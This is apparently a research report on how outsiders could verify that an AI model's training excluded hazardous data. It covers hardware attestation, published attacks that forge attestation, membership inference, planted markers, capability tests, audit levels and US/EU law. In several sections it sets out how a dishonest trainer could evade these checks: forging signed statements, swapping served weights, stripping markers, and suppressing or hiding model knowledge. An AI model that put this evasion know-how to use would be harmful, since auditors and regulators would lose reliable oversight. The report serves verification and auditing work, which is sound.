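Attested hardware could cover every step of a training run with much less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, if the verifier trusts the chip. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, and the start-up Mithril Security. AICert uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers.

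The chip has registers that software can add to but can't overwrite. To record a measurement $m$, which is the hash of a file, the chip combines it with the register's current value $r$:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \circ m)$$

The same files in the same order always give the same final value, and nobody can remove an entry without restarting the machine.

When the machine starts, it measures its firmware, bootloader, and important system files. AICert then measures the training procedure and the data, runs the training, and measures the finished weights. The chip signs the result with a secret key. A verifier checks the signature, compares the software measurements with those of approved versions, and compares the hash of the data with the one the trainer declared. The signed result therefore links a particular dataset to particular weights.

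The prototype covers only fine-tuning, uses data that is already public, and runs on machines rented from Microsoft's cloud. Aguirre and Millet say no third party has audited it and nobody has tested how well it resists attack.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's secure processors, points out that attestation proves which code a machine loaded but not that the code is correct. For an exclusion claim, someone therefore has to read the training program and confirm that it can't open files outside the committed corpus or download more data. Every machine in the cluster also has to run approved code, because a single unmeasured machine could feed in updates computed from documents outside the corpus.

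A TPM doesn't encrypt a computer's main memory, so someone who controls the machine might change the data after the chip has measured it. Newer server processors from Intel and AMD do encrypt it, and they isolate a program from the operating system and the company that runs the machine. NVIDIA has offered a similar mode on its AI processors since the H100, and cloud companies rent out machines that use it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that NVIDIA's version lacks the speed and the programming interface needed to hash the traffic between processors inside a machine, which large training runs depend on. They also object that only a few firms make such chips, which is a problem for an international agreement between governments that don't trust those firms' home countries.

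### When the trainer owns the machines

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly defeated secure processors, often with cheap equipment. A KU Leuven team built a device for less than 50 euros that extracts protected data from a server when fitted to the motherboard. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe a device for newer servers that costs under $1,000 to build from second-hand parts. They used it to extract the secret signing key from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign false statements about programs that had never run in a protected environment. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a genuine statement from a different computer while running their own work unprotected.

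*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) followed with a small device that makes a server keep using old data. On Intel's processors, the device also let the researchers forge attestation statements.

Some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a way to extract the secret behind the signing keys of AMD's first generation of these processors. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another attack on AMD's processors, in which whoever controls the machine can forge valid statements. A maker can sometimes fix such flaws with an update. But the physical attacks exploit a weakness in how the processor encrypts its memory, and according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it can't correct this in existing chips.

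Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the company's protection is not meant to cover physical attacks of this type. That is reasonable for cloud computing, where the customer fears hackers or dishonest software and the cloud company keeps strangers out of the building. With an exclusion claim, however, the trainer is the suspect, and if it owns the data centre, it can open any server and work on it for months. A large company could also afford much better equipment than the researchers had.

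A trainer might not need to tamper with every machine, because one stolen key could be enough to sign statements for work done on other processors. Publishing the statements during training prevents a trainer from forging them years later, but the trainer could still forge them at the time.

The usual remedy is to prove where the machine is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that servers in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, since an attacker has to install a device on the machine, and proposes that an organisation vouch for those servers. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) covers how to show that a protected machine is in a trusted data centre. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting statements only from specific, listed processors in places known to be secure.

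These remedies help if the trainer rents its machines from an independent cloud company, because the two would have to conspire to cheat. They do little if the trainer runs its own data centre, as several of the largest AI developers do. The verifier would then need its own guards, seals or cameras around the servers, or regular inspections for added hardware. Attestation would still be useful, because it would record what happened between inspections.

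The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 might undermine both approaches. AMD's processors sign their statements with a 384-bit elliptic curve, which is larger than the 256-bit curves that outside experts suspect are vulnerable. But some zero-knowledge systems rely on curves of about 254 bits, and a trainer who broke one might be able to prove false statements. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mainly uses hash-based proofs, which should be safer.

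### From the proof to the model people use

Even a perfect proof of training covers only one set of weights, and a company can serve another. Aguirre and Millet give the example of an auditor who correctly certifies a model, after which the provider puts a different one into production and its users have no way to tell.

For an open-weight model, anyone can rule out a swap by comparing the downloaded file's hash with the final commitment in the training record. A trainer that releases a compressed version, with each weight rounded to fewer digits, also has to prove that it made that version from the recorded weights. This proof should take much less computation than proving a training step, because it involves one simple calculation per weight.

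If users can reach the model only through a website or an app, the company could attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, showing that it came from the committed weights. These proofs are easier than proofs of training because the weights stay fixed while a model answers questions. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed a text of 2,048 tokens. They also list a much faster result from the company Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, on a single H100. If that speed holds up in ordinary use, proving every answer would be realistic for models of this size. Until then, a company could commit to all its answers and prove a random sample, as long as it didn't know in advance which answers the verifier would pick.

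Attested hardware could do the same job with less computation, by signing a statement that a server loaded the committed weights. The user must then be sure of being connected to that server. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can redirect the connection so that the user checks a genuine server's statement but sends data to a compromised server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the statement to the connection, and none prevented this. A company could use the same method to show verifiers an approved model while a different model answered the public.

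The evidence also has to cover everything that happens between pretraining and release. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their protocol for pretraining, and they list reinforcement learning as an unsolved problem. A trainer could therefore prove that its pretraining run excluded hazardous material, add that material afterwards, and then truthfully prove that it serves the resulting weights.

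## What the finished model can reveal about its training data

All the proofs described so far need the trainer's cooperation. Without it, a verifier may have only the finished model to examine, or only the answers it gives through a website.

### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Most methods start from how well the model predicts the text. If the model gives the text's tokens the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_L$, its perplexity is:

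$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_L)^{-1/L}$$

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Training on a text lowers its perplexity, but a nursery rhyme has a low perplexity in almost any model. Stronger methods therefore compare the model with similar models trained without the text, called reference models.

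A fair test of these methods needs two groups of texts that differ only in whether the trainer used them. The Pythia models were trained on their data in random order, so the texts used before and after a checkpoint partway through training form two such groups. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these groups and found that six common methods did no better than chance at telling them apart on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

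Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models to run one of the strongest known membership inference methods in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). The method did better than random guessing, but for many training texts its result was close to chance and could change with the order of the training data.

The most controlled experiment is by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran the final 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, replacing some of the data with their own documents. They paired documents of similar length, source and difficulty, and chose one from each pair by coin flip to include in training. The official model, trained on the same data apart from the replacements, served as a better reference than any available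 to a real verifier.

The table gives each method's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random training text above a random unused one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Study | What the tester had besides the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Banaei and colleagues | Nothing | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Hayes and colleagues | 128 reference models | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| Banaei and colleagues | A near-identical twin | 0.77 |

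Even with the twin, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents caught only 3.8% of those the model had trained on once. A refined score caught 8.8%. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 hazardous papers, of which 100 were in the training data. At the 3.8% detection rate, the auditor would flag about four of the 100 and 99 of the others, so only about one flagged paper in 27 would have been in the training data.

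Repetition makes detection much easier. When a paper appeared eight times, the same threshold caught about 79% of cases, though this estimate rests on only about 100 pairs. Testing many documents together also helps. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a trainer used a whole collection, if every document has a matched partner that the trainer didn't use. An auditor might therefore detect that a trainer had used an entire archive of hazardous papers, even if they couldn't confidently identify any single paper as having been used.

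A document's effect on the model shrinks as training continues. Documents that went in during the first 4,000 of the 23,852 steps kept at most 21% of their initial effect. But that initial effect was larger than for later documents, so early and late documents were about equally detectable at the end. After later training to follow instructions, 89% of the average effect remained.

### Why a positive result is not proof

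Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no test of this kind can soundly prove that a trainer used a given text. To accuse a trainer, a verifier has to show that the test rarely flags a text that the trainer left out. That false positive rate is a probability over possible training runs:

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr(\text{test flags the text} \mid \text{model trained without the text})$$

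Measuring it would mean training the model again many times without the text. An outsider doesn't have the rest of the corpus or the exact training procedure, and could rarely afford the computation.

Researchers have tried three substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues reject them all. The simplest is to run the test on texts written after the trainer finished collecting data, but these differ from older texts in subject and style. Wang and colleagues recount that on one popular benchmark built this way, a simple word-counting program that did not use the model identified 94.7% of the supposed training texts at a 5% false positive rate. The published methods had scored worse, so their apparent success may have had little to do with the model's training.

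A verifier can reduce this problem by comparing texts from just before and just after the cut-off date, but this test covers only the last few weeks of data, and the trainer may have collected from that source much earlier.

The third substitute is to compare how well the model predicts a published text and unpublished drafts of it, which the trainer can't have used. Zhang and colleagues object that a model may predict the published version better without having trained on it. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have picked Leo Osborne instead of Harry Potter. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still predict the Harry Potter version better, because Wikipedia discusses Harry Potter at length. Similarly, a model could predict a notorious pathogen paper better than its drafts because it trained on news reports and reviews of the paper,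 which a hazard filter may rightly keep.

Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect. Their model got better at predicting arXiv papers it had never trained on, because other arXiv papers were among the insertions. The improvement was 0.042 on their scale, while including the paper itself added only 0.023. Similarly, a model trained on plenty of ordinary biology could predict a hazardous paper well without having trained on it.

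More careful statistics don't remove the difficulty. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, prove limits on false accusations, for single documents and for collections. Their guarantees require a set of similar documents that the trainer definitely didn't use. The method also learns from a few documents already known to be in or out of the training data, perhaps because the developer disclosed this. A verifier checking an exclusion claim can't simply trust the developer for that information, because the claim being checked is the developer's own. If the recipe and corpus are public, a verifier can train good reference models and estimate the error rate, but can also simply search the corpus.

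### Why a negative result is weaker still

Niu and colleagues take "this document was not in the training data" as the null hypothesis, the assumption that a test tries to reject. Failing to reject it doesn't confirm it, particularly when the test misses most of what it looks for. Suppose that an auditor thinks a paper is equally likely to have been in the data or not, and uses the test that catches 3.8% at a 1% false positive rate. If the test flags the paper, the probability rises from 50% to 79%. If it doesn't, the probability becomes:

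$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.962}{0.5 \times 0.962 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 49.3\%$$

The auditor has learned almost nothing. Testing a collection is more informative if the trainer used all of it or none of it. If the trainer used only one paper in 100, the average effect is 100 times smaller, so the test needs about 10,000 times as many pairs, or about 130,000.

A dishonest trainer can also make the test fail. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who replaces a text in the training data with a version close enough to count as the same text, but chosen so that the test no longer flags the original. One replacement was enough in the paper's fine-tuning experiments. The attacker in the paper is an outsider who plants text on the web, but a trainer controls the whole corpus and could do this more easily. The attack can also make the test flag text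 that wasn't in the training data, so an enemy could make an honest trainer look guilty.

Each later training stage needs its own test. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, so there is no fixed text whose perplexity should fall. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a model's answers before and after this stage. The method reached an AUC of about 0.8 on mathematics problems, but it needs the weights from before the stage and does worse on problems the model could already solve.

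### Planted markers, watermarks and recited text

Zhang and colleagues allow three exceptions, in which a verifier can limit the false positive rate without retraining anything. In the first, someone adds a random marker to a text before the trainer collects it. A newspaper might give each article a random nine-digit number. After training, the verifier ranks the real number against alternatives that it could have used, according to how well the model predicts each one. If the trainer never used the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. With $N$ possible markers, the chance that the real one ranks among the best $k$ is:

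$$\text{FPR} \leq \frac{k}{N}$$

Counting a marker as detected when it ranks among the best 10 of 1,000 gives a false positive rate of at most 1%. The marker must be random and carry no information, so that nobody repeats it elsewhere.

A model rarely picks up a marker from a single copy. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) added the same random string to many documents and found that detection improved with the number of copies, up to about 200 in their small models. They also looked for random-looking strings already in the training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times.

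The second exception is watermarked text. Its writer, usually a language model, uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one. A model trained on enough of this text acquires the same preference. Zhang and colleagues report that this preference is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. That is 25 billion tokens in a corpus of 500 billion, so this method could expose heavy use of another company's model output but not a few hazardous papers.

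The third exception is verbatim extraction, in which the verifier gives the model the start of a text and gets the rest back word for word. If each of the next 25 tokens had only four plausible values, there would be about $10^{15}$ possible continuations. If these were equally likely, a verifier who tried 1,000 prompts would have about one chance in a trillion of matching even one text by luck.

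However, a model can recite a passage that its corpus doesn't contain. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found passages that a model could complete, removed every exact copy from the data, and trained the model again (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, 2025). The retrained model still completed about 40% of the passages, mostly because of near-copies, shorter overlapping fragments or predictable patterns such as counting. With a stricter filter for partial matches, that fell to about 1%.

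A near-copy of a dangerous protocol is just as hazardous as the original, so a trainer who claims to have excluded the protocol is hardly excused if the data contained only near-copies. Liu and colleagues also built fine-tuning datasets that made a model recite a chosen text, even though the datasets contained no long run of words from it. A trainer could use the same method to pass an exact search of its corpus and still produce a model that recites a dangerous protocol.

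Failing to extract a text is very weak evidence that the trainer left it out. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated part of this experiment, found that the passages a model could complete were often licences and other boilerplate. Hayes and colleagues estimated how hard it would be to extract each of the 713 training texts that their method had identified most confidently. Extracting the easiest one would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

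### Planting markers upstream of a filter

An auditor can also use markers to check whether a hazard filter ran. The auditor writes harmless decoys that the filter should remove and controls that it should keep. Decoys don't need dangerous content, since two terms such as "inactivated vaccine" were enough to trigger the strictest *Deep Ignorance* filter. Each group carries its own random marker, spread over many differently worded pages. The auditor puts the pages where the trainer will collect them, then tests the finished model for both markers.

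| Control marker | Decoy marker | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | The filter didn't run on these pages, or it missed many decoys |
| Found | Not found | The filter probably removed the decoys |
| Not found | Not found | The pages never reached training, or the model didn't retain the markers |
| Not found | Found | Something other than the hazard filter removed the controls |

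The controls are essential because trainers discard most web pages for ordinary reasons. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked pages of computer-generated nonsense that some websites serve to AI crawlers. The cleaning process for FineWeb, a large public corpus, kept only 3.0% of the nonsense pages that a web archive had captured. At that rate, an auditor who needed 90 copies of each marker in the corpus would have to get about 3,000 pages per marker into the archive, though sensible text should survive more often.

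Researchers have already planted content like this for other purposes. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes 20 new websites that showed every visitor a different marker to trace which crawlers supply which chatbots. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) proposes that an auditor open ordinary accounts and upload marked documents to test whether a company trains on its customers' files. An auditor could plant decoys in the same way to check data that the trainer collects from its own products.

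A dishonest trainer can get around the test in several ways. It can delete anything that looks like a random identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which studied markers in the text that AI agents read, found that a general-purpose cleaning program could remove them without knowing what they were, and concluded that such markers suit only honest operators. If the trainer deletes both markers, the auditor can at least see that the test has failed. A cleverer trainer would run its hazard filter, delete the markers from only the flagged documents, and train on the remaining text of those documents, which would look to the auditor exactly like honest filtering. The trainer could also filter the web crawl properly but take hazardous papers from an old archive where the auditor planted no markers.

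The test is therefore best at catching mistakes. If a flag set by mistake made the filter skip a trusted source, decoys planted in that source would probably expose the error, even if the auditor had no access to the company's logs.

### What the model can do

A verifier can also test the model with questions about hazardous topics. Good answers cast doubt on an exclusion claim, but the model may have inferred them from permitted biology material or exploited flaws in the questions, such as the longest answer option tending to be the right one.

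Poor answers are just as ambiguous. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models trained on unfiltered data and then given circuit-breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material. The scores were similar overall, though circuit-breaking scored slightly lower on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly lower on the harder version. A verifier with only those scores couldn't tell which models had trained on the biology. Training a model to refuse such questions, or to answer them wrongly, would create the same problem.

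A verifier who has the weights can try to elicit the knowledge by adjusting the model's internal activity until it answers a few practice questions correctly. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, even for the filtered models, but not on the harder version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the adjustments taught the models to guess better. A verifier who ran only the multiple-choice test might have concluded that a truthful exclusion claim was false.

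### How quickly the knowledge comes back

Relearning speed might distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. Fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology can't teach a model biology, so if it raises the model's hazard score, the model presumably had the knowledge already. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored only the circuit-broken models' scores, which fits this reasoning.

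Another of their experiments shows why a rising score is still not proof. They had a language model rewrite hazardous papers with false information, then trained filtered models on the result. This text should not have taught the models correct facts, but the models' scores often rose, probably because training on text that resembled biology writing made them better at guessing. A verifier should therefore fine-tune on text far from the subject and use questions whose answers are hard to guess.

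Slow relearning rules out suppression methods that break easily, such as circuit-breaking, but it doesn't show that the model never had the knowledge, because a more durable method could have suppressed it. Glarou and Jaggi's most resistant model, which had trained on some of the removed documents in order to do badly on them, relearned far more slowly than a model that had never trained on them. A verifier comparing their relearning speeds would therefore pick the wrong model as the one that had never seen the documents. To judge what counts as slow, the verifier also needs a filtered and an unfiltered model of the same design, which usually only the trainer could supply.

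No set of negative results can prove that hazardous content was excluded, because a dishonest trainer can arrange for any of these tests to find nothing, and an honest trainer will usually get the same result. Positive results are evidence against the exclusion claim, but their strength varies. A high quiz score is grounds for suspicion, while a decoy's marker or a long recited passage from a hazardous paper comes close to refuting the claim.

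The strongest positive results are more useful if the trainer has also sealed its corpus. If the model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage, and a search of the corpus finds neither the passage nor anything close to it, then either the record is incomplete or someone built the data to hide the text. In either case, the verifier has good reason to demand a replay of the training run.

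## Who would check, under what rules and at what cost

A verifier's chance of getting a replay depends on its power to enforce the demand. A member of the public can only ask for one, a regulator may be able to compel the trainer, and a rival state would have to negotiate. The table shows what five kinds of verifier could hope for.

| Verifier | Likely access | Strongest finding | What it must take on trust |
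|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Published documents and the finished model | The claim is false | Nearly the whole record |
| A customer | The same, plus whatever its contract provides | It is using the model that an auditor examined | The auditor's findings about the data |
| An accredited auditor | The corpus, logs and staff, in confidence | The sealed corpus passes an independent test, and sampled steps match the record | That the trainer showed it every dataset and machine |
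| A government institute | The same, if a law or agreement provides it | The same, using a test based on secret knowledge of threats | The same |
| A rival state | Proofs, sealed hardware and any inspections a treaty allows | Undeclared data made up no large part of the run | That no machine escaped inspection |

The public can check much more when the trainer publishes everything. Anyone can search Open-1B's corpus and replay its training steps, but few commercial trainers will allow that. A customer can ask for a warranty that the trainer's claim is true. The customer still couldn't see the data, but could sue if the claim turned out to be false, so the trainer would have more to lose by lying.

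A government institute is probably the best place to keep a list of truly dangerous documents, because it already has staff with security clearances. Checking is hardest for a rival state, which trusts neither the trainer nor the trainer's government. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without any system for verifying compliance. The chemical weapons treaty has one, but no state has ever used its procedure for challenging another state.

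### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels apply to a company's safety practices in general, so the last column below is this report's interpretation of what they would mean for exclusion claims.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access to training data | What an auditor could say about exclusion |
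|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Staff statements about training | "The model did badly on our hazard tests" |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of the data and logs | "The filter ran on the lots we sampled" |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All the data, and logs with cryptographic provenance | "The corpus passes our test, and we found no large undeclared run" |
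| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, attested hardware and surprise inspections | "This holds even if the company tried to deceive us" |

At the two lower levels, auditors can find errors but are unlikely to find fraud. An AAL-2 auditor might well discover that a trusted source had skipped the filter, if that source was in the sample, but would miss a secret training run. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers (those at or near the state of the art) and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They wrote in January 2026 that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

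An AAL-3 auditor looks for undeclared runs by accounting for the company's computing power. Brundage and colleagues give as a sample conclusion that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". For an exclusion claim, that threshold would have to be extremely low. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. For a model with 405 billion weights, the 305 million tokens in the longest *Deep Ignorance* attack would need:

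$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 7.4 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a figure of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations for training Llama 3.1 405B, so the attack would add about one part in 51,000 to that total. The 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment would add one part in 156 million. Compute accounting is unlikely to be that precise. AAL-4 is meant to catch "relatively small hidden training runs", but it isn't clear that it could catch one this small.

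### Tiers for published claims

A proposal for scientific papers takes a different approach, and limits what authors may conclude from evidence that they won't show. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, ask NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, to sort safety claims into three tiers:

- **Public:** the authors release enough for anyone to rerun the work, and can draw ordinary conclusions.
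- **Controlled:** release would be dangerous, so a confidential panel or an approved auditor examines the material, and the authors can draw strong but qualified conclusions.
- **Restricted:** nobody outside can examine the material. The authors must explain why, and can't use the claim to argue that a model is safe to release.

An exclusion claim would usually need more than one tier. Evo 2's developers published their training dataset, so the claim that it contains no genomes of certain viruses belongs in the public tier. A claim about a bioweapons filter's recall belongs in the controlled tier, because reviewers would have to see hazardous documents to check it. OpenAI's sentence about filtering gpt-oss's training data would not meet even the restricted tier's standard, which requires authors to explain what they are withholding and why.

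The proposal covers claims that a model is safe enough, but not bare measurements. "We removed 5% of the documents" would be exempt unless its authors used it to justify a release. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the objection that companies will publish elsewhere. They reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that a refusal to show evidence even in confidence is informative. The first point seems weak for exclusion claims, which tend to appear in model cards that no conference reviews. The confidential panel would also review at most five papers per conference cycle at first.

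### What the law requires

No law in the EU, California or New York requires a trainer to prove an exclusion claim. Some laws there require disclosures about data, and some penalise false statements.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover where the training data came from and how the developer curated it, including by filtering. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's 2025 template for this summary calls for a general description of how the developer removed illegal content. Most hazardous biology papers are legal, so a developer could complete the template without mentioning a bioweapons filter.

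The Act lets the Commission request information and evaluate a model through technical means, including access to source code, but it doesn't expressly mention searching the corpus. A developer that gives incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these fines.

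Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose "systemic risk", but their developers must still publish the public summary. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues noted in June 2026 that this threshold was still in force and that it depends on developers' own reports.

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) comes closest to requiring public disclosure of filtering. Developers of generative AI must post a description of their training data online, including whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and why. A sentence like OpenAI's would probably be enough. The duty began on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. Exemptions include systems built for national security or defence and available only to a federal body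 (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). The law doesn't provide for inspections and sets no penalty of its own, although California's general law on unfair competition may apply.

**California's SB 53** (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) regulates the largest models, those that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Developers of these models with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report on each model before releasing it. Neither document has to describe the training data, but a developer whose framework lists filtering as a way to reduce risk is legally required to do it.

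SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A lie about excluding bioweapons material would seem to qualify, but there are three ways out:

- Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes and perhaps some careless ones.
- The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that is already public in a similar form. A developer that had failed to remove public papers could argue that its statement didn't concern a catastrophic risk at all.
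- The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to the large developers.

A stricter, earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a later analysis by the same committee.

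**New York's RAISE Act** became law in December 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended text, New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, follows SB 53 closely, with the same size thresholds and ban on false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act doesn't require disclosure of filtering or allow inspection of data, but it lets a new state office consider further reporting requirements, which could in principle include provenance records.

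New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Legislature, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. The state is still hiring for its new AI oversight office, and *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the first full-time appointment in September. In November the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

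| Law | Disclosure of filtering | Inspection of data | Penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | To the AI Office, on request | Not expressly | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, for replies to official requests |
| AB 2013 | Public, in general terms | No | None of its own |
| SB 53 | Only if the developer's framework relies on it | No | Up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act | Only if the developer's framework relies on it | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

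Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says developers must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. But DLA Piper (2026) notes that the audit covers compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. An auditor could therefore probably demand filter logs only from a developer whose framework promised filtering, which gives developers a reason to leave it out.

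New York may follow. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in late October, that would have state-licensed examiners assess the safety practices of companies that had spent over $1 billion on frontier models in three years.

The size thresholds in these laws leave out many of the models for which exclusion claims matter most. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, is above the EU's threshold but below California's and New York's. The *Deep Ignorance* models used about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly 1/4,000 of either state's threshold.

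### Employees as a check on undeclared data

Someone has to load undeclared data into a training run, and that person knows about it. A witness can reveal things that replay is likely to miss. Suppose that five people know about a secret batch and that each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 41\%$$

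An auditor who replays 1% of the steps has a 1% chance of finding the same batch if it went into a single step. The 10% chance that any one person would report it is an invented figure, and colleagues don't decide independently, because they share loyalties and fears. A careful trainer would tell as few people as possible, and with only one person involved, the chance of a report falls to 10%. Still, potential witnesses probably add more protection against a small, deliberate addition than any affordable amount of random replay. They help less with an honest mistake, because nobody may have noticed it.

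Employees have complained that they can't easily speak up. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the letter criticised AI companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks.

SB 53 now bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the law's protections but credits it with creating a secure way to report concerns and requiring companies to tell staff their rights.

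For undeclared data, the main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who loads datasets may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but an engineer would first have to determine that a false exclusion claim was a violation. Late amendments also removed contractors from SB 53's protections, although outside firms supply and label a good deal of training data.

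Davis Wright Tremaine found no whistleblower provisions in New York's law. Illinois requires an anonymous internal process, and covered employees can also use the attorney general's hotline.

At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would also pay bounties to people who disclose unaccounted computing. A bounty for undeclared data would work the same way, but it might attract false accusations, so the verifier would need a sealed record to check them against. If an employee could name the step and the file, the verifier could go straight to that step, and replay would take far less computing.

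### A budget for one large run

The budget below is for a thorough audit of the same $100 million training run that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues used for their estimates. The run is the size of Llama 3.1 405B. At six operations per weight per token, it would use about 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 62 terabytes of text.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing the corpus and storing it for five years | Under $0.1 million | Calculation, assuming storage at $20 per terabyte per month |
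| Rerunning the hazard filter | About $0.014 million | Scaled up from the compute reported for *Deep Ignorance* |
| Storing 1,000 full checkpoints for a year | $1.4 million | Calculation, at the same storage price and 14 bytes per weight |
| Making training repeatable and hashing its intermediate results | $2 to 10 million | Estimate based partly on measurements of a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Replaying the last 5% of the run and 1% of the rest | $6 million | Share of the training cost |
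| Outside auditors with continuous access, for a year | $3 to 5 million | Reading of Brundage and colleagues' "several million" |
| Four staff to keep the records and help the auditors | $2 million | Assumption of $500,000 each |
| Total | About $15 to 25 million | |

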